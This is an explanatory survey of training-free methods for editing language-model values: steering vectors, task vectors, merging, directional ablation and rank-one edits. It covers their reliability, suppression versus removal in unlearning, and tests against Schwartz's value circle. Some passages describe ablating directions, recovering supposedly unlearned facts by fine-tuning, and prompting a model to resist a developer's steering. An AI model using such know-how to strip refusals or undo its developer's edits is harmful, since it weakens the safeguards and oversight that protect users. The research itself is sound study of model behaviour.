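# What training-free weight edits can and cannot reliably change about a language model's values

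## Model values and five ways to edit them without training

A large language model is a program that continues text. It takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), computes a probability for every token that could come next, picks one, appends it and repeats the process. A chat assistant is a language model that its developer has trained further so that the likely continuation of a question is a useful answer. That training also shapes how the assistant behaves, including whether it refuses dangerous requests, whether it flatters users and how readily it expresses doubt.

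Developers who want to change a model's values usually train it further. Researchers have also found ways to make training-free edits, in which they compute a change from the model's own internal numbers, or from the difference between two existing models, and apply it directly. These edits take little compute, but they may change the model's answers in tests without changing its values. Most of the evidence comes from open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter, with up to about 70 billion parameters (another word for weights).

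### Weights, activations and fine-tuning

A model's weights are the numbers set by training. They are stored in large matrices and stay the same between conversations. Activations are the numbers the model computes anew for each prompt as it produces an answer. "An activation" here means the whole vector at one layer for one token.

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design that stacks layers on top of one another. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information from earlier tokens to the current one, and a feed-forward block, which works on each token separately. A running vector called the residual stream connects them. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a communication channel that does no processing of its own: each layer takes its input from the stream and adds its result back in.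 Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of methods for intervening in models, put one layer into two lines, leaving out a normalisation step:

x_mid = x + attention(x)

x_next = x_mid + feedforward(x_mid)

Everything here is addition, and that is why editing by arithmetic has a chance of working. Adding a vector to the stream from outside is the same kind of operation that the layers perform anyway, and whatever enters the stream stays there until some later layer cancels it. (Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some components do this sort of clearing, so an edit at one layer can also come undone further up.)

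The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. A direction is a unit vector in that space that tracks a concept or behaviour, so activations have a larger component along it when the concept is present. It is a hypothesis that models store concepts this way. *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) bases its case for steering on a modest version of the hypothesis, that roughly linear structure is common and stable enough for interventions to work.

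Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on new data. It compares the model's output with a target, calculates which small change to each weight would reduce the error, makes those changes, and repeats this over many examples. The targets may be answers to imitate, or pairs of answers with one marked as better. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) used 4,000 such pairs for each of 49 values drawn from the constitution that Anthropic publishes for its models.

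### A behaviour, a disposition and a value

A behaviour is a single thing a model does, such as telling a user that a mediocre poem is brilliant. A disposition is a stable tendency to behave in a certain way across many situations, such as praising any poem, business plan or wrong sum that a user offers. A value is a disposition that shows consistently in the model's judgements, stated preferences and choices. For example, a model that praises everything ranks pleasing people above telling the truth if it also judges a kind lie better than an honest review, describes itself as putting people's feelings first, and picks the pleasing answer over the true one when it cannot give both.

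There is no agreed definition of a value. Anthropic's *Values in the Wild* (2025), a catalogue of 3,307 values found in real conversations, counts any normative consideration that bears on an output. That works for a catalogue but is too broad for judging an edit. Liu and colleagues use a stricter definition from the psychologist Milton Rokeach, who described values as standards that guide action and show most clearly under challenge. Each of their test scenarios puts two values in conflict by offering exactly two actions, one favored by each value. If a model consistently chooses the honest action over the pleasing one, that is evidence that it puts honesty first, which conversations without such a conflict would not provide.

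Choices are only one of the three places to look for a model's values, and the three don't always agree. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) turned statements from psychological questionnaires into 2,262 situations in which a user asks for advice, and tested 25 models on them. Models that endorsed thinking before acting often recommended the impulsive course.

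Questionnaire scores can also reflect a habit of picking high or low numbers regardless of what the item says. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, gave 56 models a personality inventory that contains opposed items, such as "I worry about things" and "I keep my cool". An anxious person agrees with the first and rejects the second, while a respondent who habitually picks high numbers agrees with both. Such habits accounted for 81–90% of the differences between models, compared with 9–16% of the differences between people. An edit that changes a questionnaire score may therefore have changed only which end of the scale the model favours.

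Sycophancy comprises several separable behaviours. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, distinguished agreement with a user's false claim (such as 18 − 12 = 5) from agreement with a true claim and from praise of the user. In early layers, the activation directions for the two kinds of agreement are almost the same, with a cosine similarity of about 0.99, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular. By layer 25, the similarity is about 0.07. The direction for praise stays nearly perpendicular to both in every layer. When the researchers added one of these directions to the activations of Qwen3-30B-Instruct, the matching behaviour changed a great deal and the others hardly changed. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from outputs alone, finding that praise and agreement can each occur without the other. An edit that stops a model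 from praising users may therefore leave it just as willing to confirm their mistakes.

### The five edits

Steering adds a vector to the activations while the model runs. To get the vector, researchers usually run the model on texts that show the behaviour and on texts that show its opposite, average the activations in each group and subtract one average from the other. With h for the activation, v for the steering vector and α for the strength (negative to weaken the behaviour):

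h′ = h + αv

A task vector is what fine-tuning did to the weights, stored as a difference: τ = W_tuned − W_base. Adding it to a model should bring in what the fine-tuning taught, and subtracting it should take that away:

W′ = W + ατ

Merging combines the weights of two or more models of the same shape into one. The simplest merge is a weighted average of models A and B:

W′ = λA + (1 − λ)B

If both models were trained from the same base, averaging their weights gives the base plus half of each model's task vector, so merging is closely related to adding task vectors.

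Directional ablation deletes a direction instead of adding one. It measures how far the activation extends along a unit vector r and subtracts that much:

h′ = h − (h·r)r

Applying the same operation to a weight matrix W that writes to the residual stream gives W′ = W − r(rᵀW), whose output has no component along r.

A rank-one edit adds to a weight matrix the product of one column vector u and one row vector kᵀ:

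W′ = W + ukᵀ

For an input h, the output changes by u(k·h), so k determines which inputs trigger the edit and how strongly, and u determines what the edit adds. According to *Steer2Edit* (2026), which turns steering vectors into edits of this form, such an edit is the smallest modification that can give a linear map a directional effect. Directional ablation of a single matrix also fits the formula, with u = −r and k = Wᵀr.

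### How "training-free" to take the name

"Training-free" means that the model being edited isn't trained, but some of these methods rely on other models that were. A task vector requires a second model that has been fine-tuned to show the behaviour. Perin, Boscaini and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free Task Vectors for LLM Behavioral Control*, object to this requirement because every new trait needs its own fine-tuning run. They instead build rank-one edits from forward passes, which are ordinary runs of the model that do not update its weights. Merging also depends on earlier training, because someone had to train each of the models being merged.

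Rank-one editing of facts is different because the usual methods involve a small optimisation. To make a model give a new answer to a question, such as which city a landmark stands in, they search for a change to a small part of the model by minimising an error. Zhang and colleagues therefore classify them as "Targeted Optimization", whose general objective has one term for the desired new behaviour and another for preserving existing behaviours.

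Steering needs no training, but by default it doesn't edit the weights. The vector has to be added at every token, and deleting the code that adds it restores the original model. Steering becomes a weight edit when it is embedded in the model's parameters. *Transmuting prompts into weights* (Mazzawi, Dherin and colleagues, 2025) does this by writing averaged activation differences into a model's biases and matrices. The embedded version can behave quite differently from the run-time one, so results for run-time steering need to be tested again on the embedded version. When Perin and colleagues prompted Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to be sycophantic, a judge model scored its answers at 92 out of 100 for sycophancy. Run-time steering lowered the score to 54, and their weight edit, built from steering vectors, lowered it to 15.

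### Four questions to ask of an edit

*Did it have the intended effect?* The size of the effect depends heavily on the measure. The drop from 92 to 15 comes from a test in which the prompt demanded sycophancy; without such a prompt, the unedited model scored under 4. Perin and colleagues also tested the edited model on separate questions in which users state their opinions. There the sycophancy score fell from 95 to 92 on questions about language technology, from 91 to 88 on philosophy and from 83 to 75 on politics, so most of the tendency remained. All of these tests measure a behaviour or at most a disposition, not what the model judges to be good.

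An edit is specific if it leaves the model's other traits and abilities alone. Researchers mostly check this with general benchmarks such as MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. These benchmarks can detect severe damage. For example, one method that Perin and colleagues used for comparison, which requires fine-tuning, suppressed hallucination in the Llama model but cut its GSM8K score from 77% to 0.3%. Benchmarks are much worse at detecting changes in neighbouring traits. The training-free edit against hallucination left the MMLU score at 68%, but it also cut the score for "evil" answers from 95 to 26 and the score for sycophancy from 92 to 51. These side effects are welcome, but another edit could have unwelcome ones without changing the MMLU score.

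It is hard to predict which other values will shift when one is changed. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned models on one value at a time and measured how much each model shifted on 66 values. Similarity between the written descriptions of two values barely predicted whether training on one would shift the other (a rank correlation of 0.05). Similarity between the activations that go with acting on the two values was a better predictor (0.45). The experiment used training, so it is only indirect evidence about weight edits, but it is a reason to doubt that editing one value will leave another unchanged just because their names are unrelated.

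*Durability* is how far the effect survives later training or other changes to the model. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can fine-tune it, and many people do so for reasons unrelated to the edit. Ostermann and colleagues compare methods of adaptation on eight criteria, but durability is not among them. They count nearly the opposite in favour of steering, which is that a developer can switch it off at once. This helps a developer who is experimenting, but it is a defect for one who releases a model and wants the edit to hold.

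Verifying an edit means checking that it is present and that it works. Someone with both the original and the edited weights can check that it is present by subtracting one set from the other. Checking that it works is harder, because many different internal mechanisms can produce the same outputs. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026), which applies Aristotle's idea of character to language models, proposes a test that disturbs the model's internal state, then stops and observes whether it returns to a state that fits the context. A stable disposition should return, whereas a response that depends on the disturbance should fade once it stops.

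### Suppression and removal

A model may stop showing a behaviour in tests but still contain the mechanism that produced it. Research on unlearning, which tries to make models forget dangerous or private information, has several ways of distinguishing removal from concealment. *Position* (2026), a paper on the overuse of the term "unlearning", gives the strictest definition, under which a model has unlearned some data only if it is approximately equivalent to a model retrained without that data. Anything less counts as suppression, editing or alignment. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) adds an intermediate category, in which the knowledge is weaker inside the model but partly recoverable.

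A more practical measure is the amount of training needed to restore the behaviour in the edited model, divided by the amount needed to teach it to a comparable model that never had it. If the behaviour no longer appears in tests, a ratio far below one means the edit only suppressed it, while a ratio of about one means the edit removed it. There is some reason to expect small edits to suppress behaviour rather than remove it. *SoK* (2025), a survey of unlearning, holds that true removal often requires changing all of a model's parameters, and a rank-one edit may change only one matrix.

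Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, measured how much training a model needs to relearn a lost skill. They trained some small chess models without the signal that teaches how to answer a check. They let others learn the skill, then removed it by withdrawing the signal or by unlearning. When they restored the signal, models that had never had the skill needed 5 to 20 times as many tokens as models that had lost it and started from the same score. The ratio of relearning tokens to first-time learning tokens is between 0.05 and 0.2, which counts as suppression.

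Their other results show that the ratio is easy to misread. Attempts to remove subject–verb agreement from web-text models of 300 million parameters never pushed the skill down to the never-taught level. Yet the never-taught models needed only 0.8 to 2.7 times as many tokens to learn it as the models put through removal, which could be mistaken for evidence that removal had worked. The ratio also depends on the baseline. At their most advanced checkpoints, chess models that had never been taught to answer a check learned to do so with less than 1% of the tokens that a model starting from scratch needs, or 3–8% counting a warm-up phase. Compared with a model starting from scratch, even a skill that was never there would look merely suppressed, so the comparison has to be with a never-taught model that is equally good at everything else.

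For facts, fine-tuning can test whether unlearning removed the information from a model's weights. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) took models that had supposedly forgotten a set of facts, fine-tuned them on some of those facts, and tested them on others that nobody could guess from the first batch. The models regained 88% of their accuracy from before unlearning. The fine-tuning could not have taught them the missing answers, so the information must still have been in the weights.

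Dispositions can't be divided up that way. Briefly training a model to flatter poets may well teach it to flatter entrepreneurs too, whether or not the edit left any of the original disposition behind. If flattery returns quickly, the model could be recovering the old disposition or learning it anew. The only way to tell is to compare how much training the edited model needs with how much a model that never had the disposition needs. Marosi and Antal could keep checks out of chess games to make that comparison, but nobody has a large body of human writing with the flattery removed.

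It is also unclear what an edit would have to remove. Any capable model can flatter on request, and should be able to, for example when writing dialogue for a courtier. *EigenBench* (2025) gave five models five different persona instructions each and scored the values in their answers; the persona explained 79% of the variation and the underlying model 21%. So an edit can at best stop a model from flattering by default, and a prompt could still make it flatter. Flattery also comes in degrees, unlike the correctness of a fact, so the experimenter has to decide how much, and of which kind, counts as its return. The closest comparison to a model that never learned to flatter is probably the same model before it was fine-tuned into an assistant, but that model was also trained on a great deal of flattery.

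## Adding a steering vector: a test on fifty behaviours

Steering is the easiest of the five edits to try because it needs only example texts and access to the model's activations. Its results also matter for directional ablation and some rank-one edits, which start from the same kind of vector.

### Building the vector and adding it

Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, describes the usual recipe, called Contrastive Activation Addition. One of the test behaviours is short-sightedness, and a typical question offers the model 10 dollars now or 100 dollars after a week. Building and using the vector takes four steps:

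1. Write the question out twice, once followed by the letter of the short-sighted answer and once by the letter of the patient one.
2. Run the model on both texts and record the activation at that final letter, at one chosen layer. Braun used layer 13 of the 32 layers in Llama 2 7B Chat.
3. Do this for many questions (250 in Braun's experiments), average the activations for each kind of answer, and subtract the patient average from the short-sighted one.
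4. While the model answers new questions, multiply the difference by a strength and add it to the activation at the same layer, for every token.

The two texts in a pair differ only in the last letter, so the subtraction cancels the topic and wording. Ideally, only the difference between short-sightedness and patience remains.

Two dimensions are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose the short-sighted average is (1.6, 2.8) and the patient average is (1, 2). The difference is d = (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1. If the activation for a new question is h = (2, 1) and the strength is 2, then

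h′ = (2, 1) + 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3.2, 2.6)

The component along d was 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2, and now it is 4. The component at right angles to d still has size 1. So at this layer the edit changes only the component along d, but later layers process the whole vector and can spread the change to other directions.

A real difference vector seldom has length 1. If d were (3, 4), which points the same way but has length 5, a strength of 2 would move the activation five times as far, so strengths from different studies can't be compared directly. In *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tried both mean differences and vectors taken from a trained classifier. On two of their three models, the classifier's vectors needed strengths about 20 times larger for a comparable effect.

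### Fifty behaviours in one model

In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours in five groups: personality traits, misaligned behaviours such as deception and sycophancy, stock characters such as pirates, public figures such as Marie Curie, and matters of style such as capital letters. For each behaviour, they wrote five prompts that elicit it and five that elicit its opposite or something neutral. They paired each prompt with 20 questions and used the resulting 200 examples to compute a vector for that behaviour at layer 15.

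They compared steering with simply telling the model what to be ("You are", then a description, then the question). GPT-4.1 scored the answers from 0 to 100 on how strongly they showed the trait, how relevant they were to the question and how coherent they were. The average trait scores for four of the groups were:

| Group | Steering | Prompting the same model |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 90.8 | 87.9 |
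| Misaligned behaviours | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Stock characters | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Results for style varied. Steering produced double spacing without trouble, but on capital letters it often did worse than prompting.

Bas and Novak conclude that steering can shift a disposition the model already has but can't supply knowledge. A Marie Curie vector may change the tone of an answer without making the model mention radium. The results for individual behaviours fit this pattern. Steering scored more than 60 points above prompting on hallucination, but 40 to 60 points below it on Marie Curie and the doctor persona.

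If that is right, it is encouraging for editing values, which are closer to dispositions than to biographical facts. But the trait scores overstate how well the method works, because a steered answer can score highly for neuroticism while ignoring the question. Average relevance under steering was 44.0, compared with 78.6 and 82.4 for the two prompting baselines (the second used GPT-4), and coherence was 49.3, compared with about 88. Bas and Novak also warn that a judge model may score caricatures higher, because an exaggerated trait is easier to detect.

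The ranking of the groups is also uncertain. When Bas and Novak varied the vector's strength, stock characters and style cues reached the highest peak scores, while personality traits and misaligned behaviours peaked lower and declined sooner. This is hard to reconcile with the averages in the table, so the split between dispositions and knowledge may depend on how one summarises the results.

The tests have two other limits as evidence about values. All 50 pushed the model towards a trait, but a developer worried about sycophancy wants to push the model away from it. The scores also measure only how answers read in conversation. Steering human values, and checking whether a model's judgements and choices change along with its words, requires a different kind of test.

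### Why more strength stops helping

Bas and Novak tried strengths from 1 to 20. The trait score typically climbed to a peak at a low or moderate strength, then fell. Relevance and coherence dropped throughout and approached zero at the largest strengths.

The two-dimensional example shows part of the reason. Before each block reads the residual stream, the model rescales the vector to a standard size, so only the proportions of its components matter. The part of h at right angles to d stands for everything other than the trait, including the user's question. Without steering, it is 45% as long as the whole vector. That falls to 24% at strength 2 and to under 5% at strength 20, so the later layers receive very little of the question.

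*Why Steering Works* (2026) attributes the damage to activations leaving the small region where they tend to cluster, because the later layers decode vectors outside that region less reliably. The paper assumes, rather than derives, that stronger steering pushes activations further out. Whether or not that assumption holds, the trait score has to fall eventually, because an answer that has collapsed into repetition can't show much of the trait.

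Fan and colleagues found the same curve on a much larger scale. They steered three small models (1.7 to 3 billion parameters) towards 150 concepts on 50 prompts, at many strengths, and had a judge model label 1.4 million outputs. They counted an output as a success if it answered the prompt coherently and showed the concept, and they excluded cases where the concept appeared without steering. Across all strengths, only 11% to 23% of outputs succeeded, depending on the model and the method, and the success rate stayed low even at the better strengths. Surface features such as emojis and capital letters had the lowest success rates, at 7% to 15%. Bas and Novak also had trouble with capitals.

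The best strength also differed widely between concepts, and somewhat less between prompts. For some concepts, the output went from no visible effect to gibberish within a narrow range of strengths. Fan and colleagues trained a classifier to predict, from the activations for the first few generated tokens, whether the finished answer would be under-steered, successful or over-steered. Using it to pick a strength for each prompt, they recovered about 98% of the successes that an exhaustive search finds, while generating about 11% as many tokens. This works for run-time steering, but a vector embedded in the weights has one strength for every prompt, so some prompts will get too little steering and others too much.

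Building a steering vector from more examples helps a little. For a vegan persona, Bas and Novak found that vectors built from few examples worked best at low strengths, while vectors built from more examples kept improving at higher strengths. Averaging over more examples removes noise, so less of the vector points in irrelevant directions. But some concepts are harder to steer. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) compared theoretical curves for a concept's probability with real outputs and found that they matched less closely for lying than for joy.

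### Why a wide gap between examples did not predict success

Across their 50 behaviours, Bas and Novak found no relationship between the size of the gap between the two sets of examples and the trait score after steering (r = −0.045, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one). If larger gaps had gone with higher scores, one could have used the examples alone to predict whether a vector would work, which would save a lot of trial and error.

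Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, found the opposite. Across six models and 38 datasets, separation predicted steerability well (r = 0.76). They divided the gap by the spread of the examples:

separation = (distance between the two averages)² ÷ (variance of the positive examples + variance of the negative examples)

Using the ratio instead of the raw gap can reverse a ranking. Suppose one behaviour has averages 10 units apart and a variance of 400 in each group, while another has averages 2 units apart and a variance of 0.25. The first behaviour has the larger raw gap, but the second has the higher ratio, 8 to 0.125. When examples are widely scattered, the difference between the averages may depend largely on which examples happened to be included. Bhattarai and Alhanai checked this on artificial data in which they had planted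 the true direction. The ratio closely tracked how well the computed vector recovered that direction (a rank correlation of 0.91).

Bas and Novak's measure didn't account for spread. They describe it both as a difference in activations and as a difference in trait scores between the two sets of examples, so it isn't entirely clear what failed to predict success. The two studies also define success differently. Bas and Novak used the trait score of a free-form answer, which can be high because the model already tends to behave that way, and which drops if the text becomes incoherent. Bhattarai and Alhanai used multiple-choice questions and measured how far the balance between two fixed answers shifts as the strength increases. Bhattarai and Alhanai's ratio therefore probably predicts how strongly a vector shifts the model's answers, but they didn't test whether the steered model still writes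 usable text.

Vector length may also explain some of their correlation, because a wider gap makes a longer vector, which pushes harder at the same nominal strength. Length can't explain all of it, since a measure that ignores length did nearly as well. That measure compares the direction of the difference between each pair of examples with the direction of the average difference. Its correlations with steerability ranged from 0.63 to 0.82 across the six models, against 0.69 to 0.82 for the ratio.

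### Why one vector fails on many prompts

A steering vector can work on average and still fail on many examples. *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) was the first work to report how much the effect varies from one example to the next, and it found that for some concepts the vector had the opposite of its intended effect. One cause was bias in the examples. If the vector picks up a preference for the answer "Yes", for instance, it will push the wrong way on every question where the desired answer is "No". The paper also found that vectors carry over less well to new settings when they push a model towards something it doesn't normally do, which is what a developer would want one for.

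Braun measured these failures on 36 datasets about the personality and attitudes of AI assistants. Steering made the desired answer less likely on about a third of the test questions. This share ranged from 3% to 50% across datasets, and at 50% steering is no better than chance at moving the model towards the desired answer.

The best explanation Braun found is that the example pairs point in different directions. If one pair of texts differs by (1, 1) and another by (1, −1), the average is (1, 0), which matches neither. If the second pair differs by (−1, −1), the average is zero and there is no steering vector. The individual differences were about twice as long as their average in the most steerable datasets and more than four times as long in the least steerable, where most of what the examples contributed had cancelled out. Steering had larger effects and fewer reversals in datasets whose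 pairs pointed in similar directions, and in datasets whose positive and negative examples overlapped less along the steering vector.

Better prompts did not make steering reliable. Braun built vectors from seven types of prompt, some with explicit instructions or worked examples added. Some of the vectors pointed in almost unrelated directions, with cosine similarities as low as 0.07, but they performed about equally well. Each type still shifted the model the wrong way on between 29% and 43% of questions. Behaviours that were hard to steer with one type of prompt were generally hard to steer with the others. Braun concludes that the model doesn't represent some behaviours along a single direction, so no single vector can control them. This is plausible, but the evidence is correlational and comes from one older model answering multiple-choice questions.

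*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) tests whether a concept in a model's middle layers is already in a form that the output can use. The test feeds an activation from a middle layer straight into the model's final step, skipping the layers between, and checks whether the right word comes out. Across 24 simple concepts and five models, steering tended to work better when the right word came out more often at the best layer (rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.91).

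Steering can fail at a layer even when information about the concept is present there. In Gemma 2 2B, a trained classifier could sort the examples by concept with over 93% accuracy at every layer, yet steering in the early layers had no effect. When Billa steered the model from London towards Paris at layer 13 of 26, the model's answers did not change. With steering at layer 22, the model placed Big Ben in "the heart of Paris".

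Bas and Novak's result for public figures is somewhat doubtful because they steered only at layer 15 of 32, and Billa found that factual concepts become usable in roughly the last quarter of the layers, including in Llama 3.1 8B. Steering towards Marie Curie might have worked better at layer 25. By contrast, Billa could steer refusal from the middle layers onwards in a smaller Llama model, so a middle layer may suit dispositions better than facts. Bas and Novak say that searching over several layers might let them steer some of the behaviours they could not.

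Billa also sorted the prompts on which steering failed into four types, for three groups of factual questions. In the most common type (30–90% of failures), the prompt's activation already pointed away from the steering vector, which Billa takes to mean that the model did not encode the concept for that prompt. Another 10–35% were near misses that looked like successes internally, with the desired word ranked second to fifth. In 10–27%, the later layers amplified small disturbances so much that the result was unpredictable. In the remaining 10% or so, the activation barely registered the concept. Slightly stronger steering is an obvious remedy only for the near misses. The percentages may not carry over to values, because these questions all had one-word answers and no single word marks an answer as honest or kind.

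### A model that corrects itself while steering continues

Steering can also work at first and then stop working partway through an answer. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked five models everyday questions, such as how to organise a closet, while steering them towards unrelated topics. They took the vectors from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that splits activations into many features, each with its own direction. For each feature, they set the steering strength so that the model's first attempt scored about 30 out of 100.

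In one case, Llama-3.3-70B answered a question about how to calculate probability while a vector steered it towards body positions. The model began by discussing standing, sitting and lying down, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and started again with a reasonable explanation. The judge model gave the first attempt 0 and the second 75. The vector was still active during the second attempt, which included a stray reference to Snell's law of optics.

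Llama-3.3-70B restarted in 7.4% of 4,877 answers, and in 3.8% the final attempt was better than the first. McKenzie and colleagues call this endogenous steering resistance. The four smaller models, with 2 to 27 billion parameters, all stayed below 1%. The difference could be due to size, architecture or training. The count includes only explicit restarts, so it excludes cases where a model drifted back to the question without comment.

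The restarts come from the steering: with it switched off, the models produced none in 7,892 answers. Vectors computed from Wikipedia article titles gave a similar rate of 3.6%, so the restarts are not specific to the autoencoder.

A natural interpretation is that the model detects that something is interfering with its activations. The next control makes that unnecessary. McKenzie and colleagues took off-topic openings from steered answers and had the unsteered model continue them as if they were its own. It restarted in 7% to 13.5% of cases, more often than the 2–3% in comparable steered runs, and about 95% of its corrections succeeded, against about 50% under steering. So off-topic text is enough to trigger a restart, and the steering makes recovery harder. (Whether a model can detect steering as such is a separate question.)

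The model's ability to stay on topic after it restarts is harder to explain. Part of the reason is that on-topic text makes more on-topic text likely. To measure this effect, McKenzie and colleagues compared the relevance of three kinds of steered text from 447 cases. Steered text with nothing before it scored 8.7, steered text that followed an on-topic passage as long as the model's correction scored 30.4, and the model's own text after a correction scored 54.5. Recent on-topic text therefore accounts for about half of the improvement. The rest could come from the particular wording of the correction, which may guide the model better than generic on-topic text, or from an internal mechanism that counteracts the vector.

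There is some evidence that features inside the model contribute to these corrections. McKenzie and colleagues found 26 features whose activity differed between on-topic and off-topic answers. Switching them off lowered the rate of successful correction from 3.8% to 2.8%. Switching off random features with similar activity gave a rate of 4.2%, which is within the margin of error of the original 3.8%. On 20 new prompts, switching off the 26 features lowered the rate from 5.0% to 3.8%, a difference of only about three answers in 240. Most of the corrections still happened without these features.

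Resistance, at 3.8%, is a smaller problem for steering than choosing the wrong strength or layer, but a prompt can increase it. When McKenzie and colleagues prompted Llama-3.3-70B to stop and get back on track after going off-topic, it restarted in 31.7% of answers and improved in 14.8%. A user who can write the prompt may therefore be able to undo part of a developer's steering.

I would not expect models to correct themselves at the same rate when steered towards a value, and McKenzie and colleagues leave that case open. They chose concrete topics because models have difficulty recognising abstract steering as abnormal. A flattering answer to a question about closets is still about closets, so the text may contain nothing to prompt a correction.

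## Steering a value: whether judgements, self-descriptions and choices move together

Most of the vectors so far targeted a topic, a trait or a single behaviour. A value is harder to test, because a vector can change one of a model's judgements, self-descriptions or choices without changing the other two. Psychologists have studied how people's values support and conflict with one another, and their results can be used to check whether a vector has captured a value or only something that often accompanies it.

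### Schwartz's circle of values

The psychologist Shalom Schwartz distinguishes ten basic values: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence and universalism (concern for all people and for nature). Pursuing one can help or hinder another. For example, according to Common Cause Foundation's *The Values Map*, achievement is compatible with power but conflicts with benevolence, because wanting success for oneself tends to weaken the wish to help others.

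Schwartz places the values on a circle, with compatible values side by side and conflicting ones across from each other. *Schwartz Value Theory* reduces the circle to two main conflicts. Self-enhancement (power, achievement, hedonism) opposes self-transcendence (benevolence, universalism), and openness to change (self-direction, stimulation) opposes conservation (tradition, conformity, security). Later versions split the ten values into 19 or 20 narrower ones.

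Suppose a vector makes a model choose more benevolent answers. If it captures benevolence, it should also make the model favour universalism more and power less, although nobody built it to do either. We would have no reason to expect that pattern if the vector captured only a preference for answers containing the word "help". According to Schwartz (2022), the trade-off among competing values guides people's attitudes and behaviour, so a change in one value should show up as a change in priorities.

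This test is in tension with specificity. An edit that raised benevolence and changed nothing else would be perfectly specific, but it would be suspect under Schwartz's theory, which predicts that some other values would change too. Side effects that the theory predicts are therefore evidence that the edit worked, and only unpredicted ones count against it. Because the theory describes people, and a model could have stable values arranged differently, failing the test is weaker evidence than passing it.

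### Whether steering vectors form the same circle

*Steering Geometry* (Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues, 2026) ran this test on 20 values and seven steering methods. It used about 26,000 questions, each with one answer that expresses a value and one that is neutral about it. Most of the questions came from a collection of arguments that crowdworkers had labelled with values.

For each value, they measured the average shift that steering produced in the activations, subtracted the average over all 20 values, and computed the cosine similarity of every pair. The theory places the 20 values 18° apart on a circle, so it predicts a similarity of cos 18° = 0.95 for neighbours, 0 for values a quarter of the circle apart and −1 for opposites. The score is the rank correlation between predicted and measured similarities over all 190 pairs.

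Four of the methods compute the vector from activations, as the mean-difference recipe in the previous section does. The other three derive it from an output objective, so they can return any direction that makes the desired answer more likely. The table compares the two groups on base models, which have not had assistant training. Gain is the increase, in percentage points, in how often the model picks the answer that expresses the target value.

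| Methods | Match with circle, Qwen3.5-9B | Gain | Match with circle, Llama 3.1 8B | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computed from activations | 0.27 to 0.51 | 9.4 to 11.7 | 0.31 to 0.50 | 6.6 to 19.9 |
| Derived from an output objective | 0.03 to 0.12 | 5.5 to 9.6 | −0.05 to 0.11 | 6.0 to 7.5 |

Abootorabi and colleagues conclude that the output-based methods steer about as well as the activation-based ones but probably rely on shortcuts. That is a fair reading of the Qwen results, where two of the three output-based methods came close to the activation-based methods' gains. On Llama, three of the four activation-based methods gained more than twice as much as any output-based one, so they may have just produced better vectors. The evidence that methods can steer equally well while differing in how well they capture a value's meaning therefore comes mainly from Qwen.

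Better geometry went with more consistent behaviour. The researchers steered the model towards each value, tested it on the other 19, and measured how steadily the effect declined with distance around the circle, where a score of 1 means a perfectly steady decline. On Qwen, the activation-based methods scored between 0.33 and 0.83 and the others between 0.08 and 0.20. On Llama, the output-based methods had negative scores, so they tended to strengthen opposing values more than neighbouring ones.

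These scores are relative. Before computing them, the researchers subtracted each vector's average effect on the other values, along with each tested value's average response. If a benevolence vector raises universalism by 12 points and power by 4, and its average effect is 8, subtracting that average leaves +4 and −4, so power appears to have fallen. The scores would therefore look the same whether good vectors suppressed opposing values, as the paper says they do, or raised them less than other values. It is also unclear how much geometry adds as a predictor. Across the 14 combinations of method and model, geometry predicted the spread to other values better than the plain accuracy gain did, but the two correlations differed by only 0.06 on one measure and 0.18 on the other.

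Part of the circle may come from the labels, because one argument can have several value labels. If neighbouring values share arguments, their vectors will be similar for that reason alone. When Abootorabi and colleagues used single-label examples wherever they could (about half the total), the mean-difference score on Qwen fell from 0.46 to 0.32. The score for unsteered activations also fell, from 0.22 to 0.12, and the gap between the two groups of methods remained.

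After instruction tuning, the training that turns a base model into an assistant, the mean-difference score on Qwen dropped from 0.46 to 0.24. This is the more worrying result for anyone who wants to edit an assistant. Larger models scored higher (0.46 at 9 billion parameters against 0.25 at 0.8 billion), but small differences deserve little weight because the paper reports both 0.37 and 0.50 for the same method on Llama 3.1 8B.

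All of this concerns which of two written answers a model prefers. That is closer to a judgement than to conduct.

### Moral judgements that leak into grammar and prices

Schwartz's theory covers how values relate to one another, but "good" can also describe a sentence's grammar or a watch's economic value. In *Value Entanglement*, Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026) tested whether models distinguish moral, grammatical and economic good. They took 17 sentences about acts ranging from donating a kidney to selling counterfeit cancer medicine, and wrote four versions of each with increasing numbers of grammatical errors. In another set, they added an irrelevant object, such as a watch, to each sentence at four price levels.

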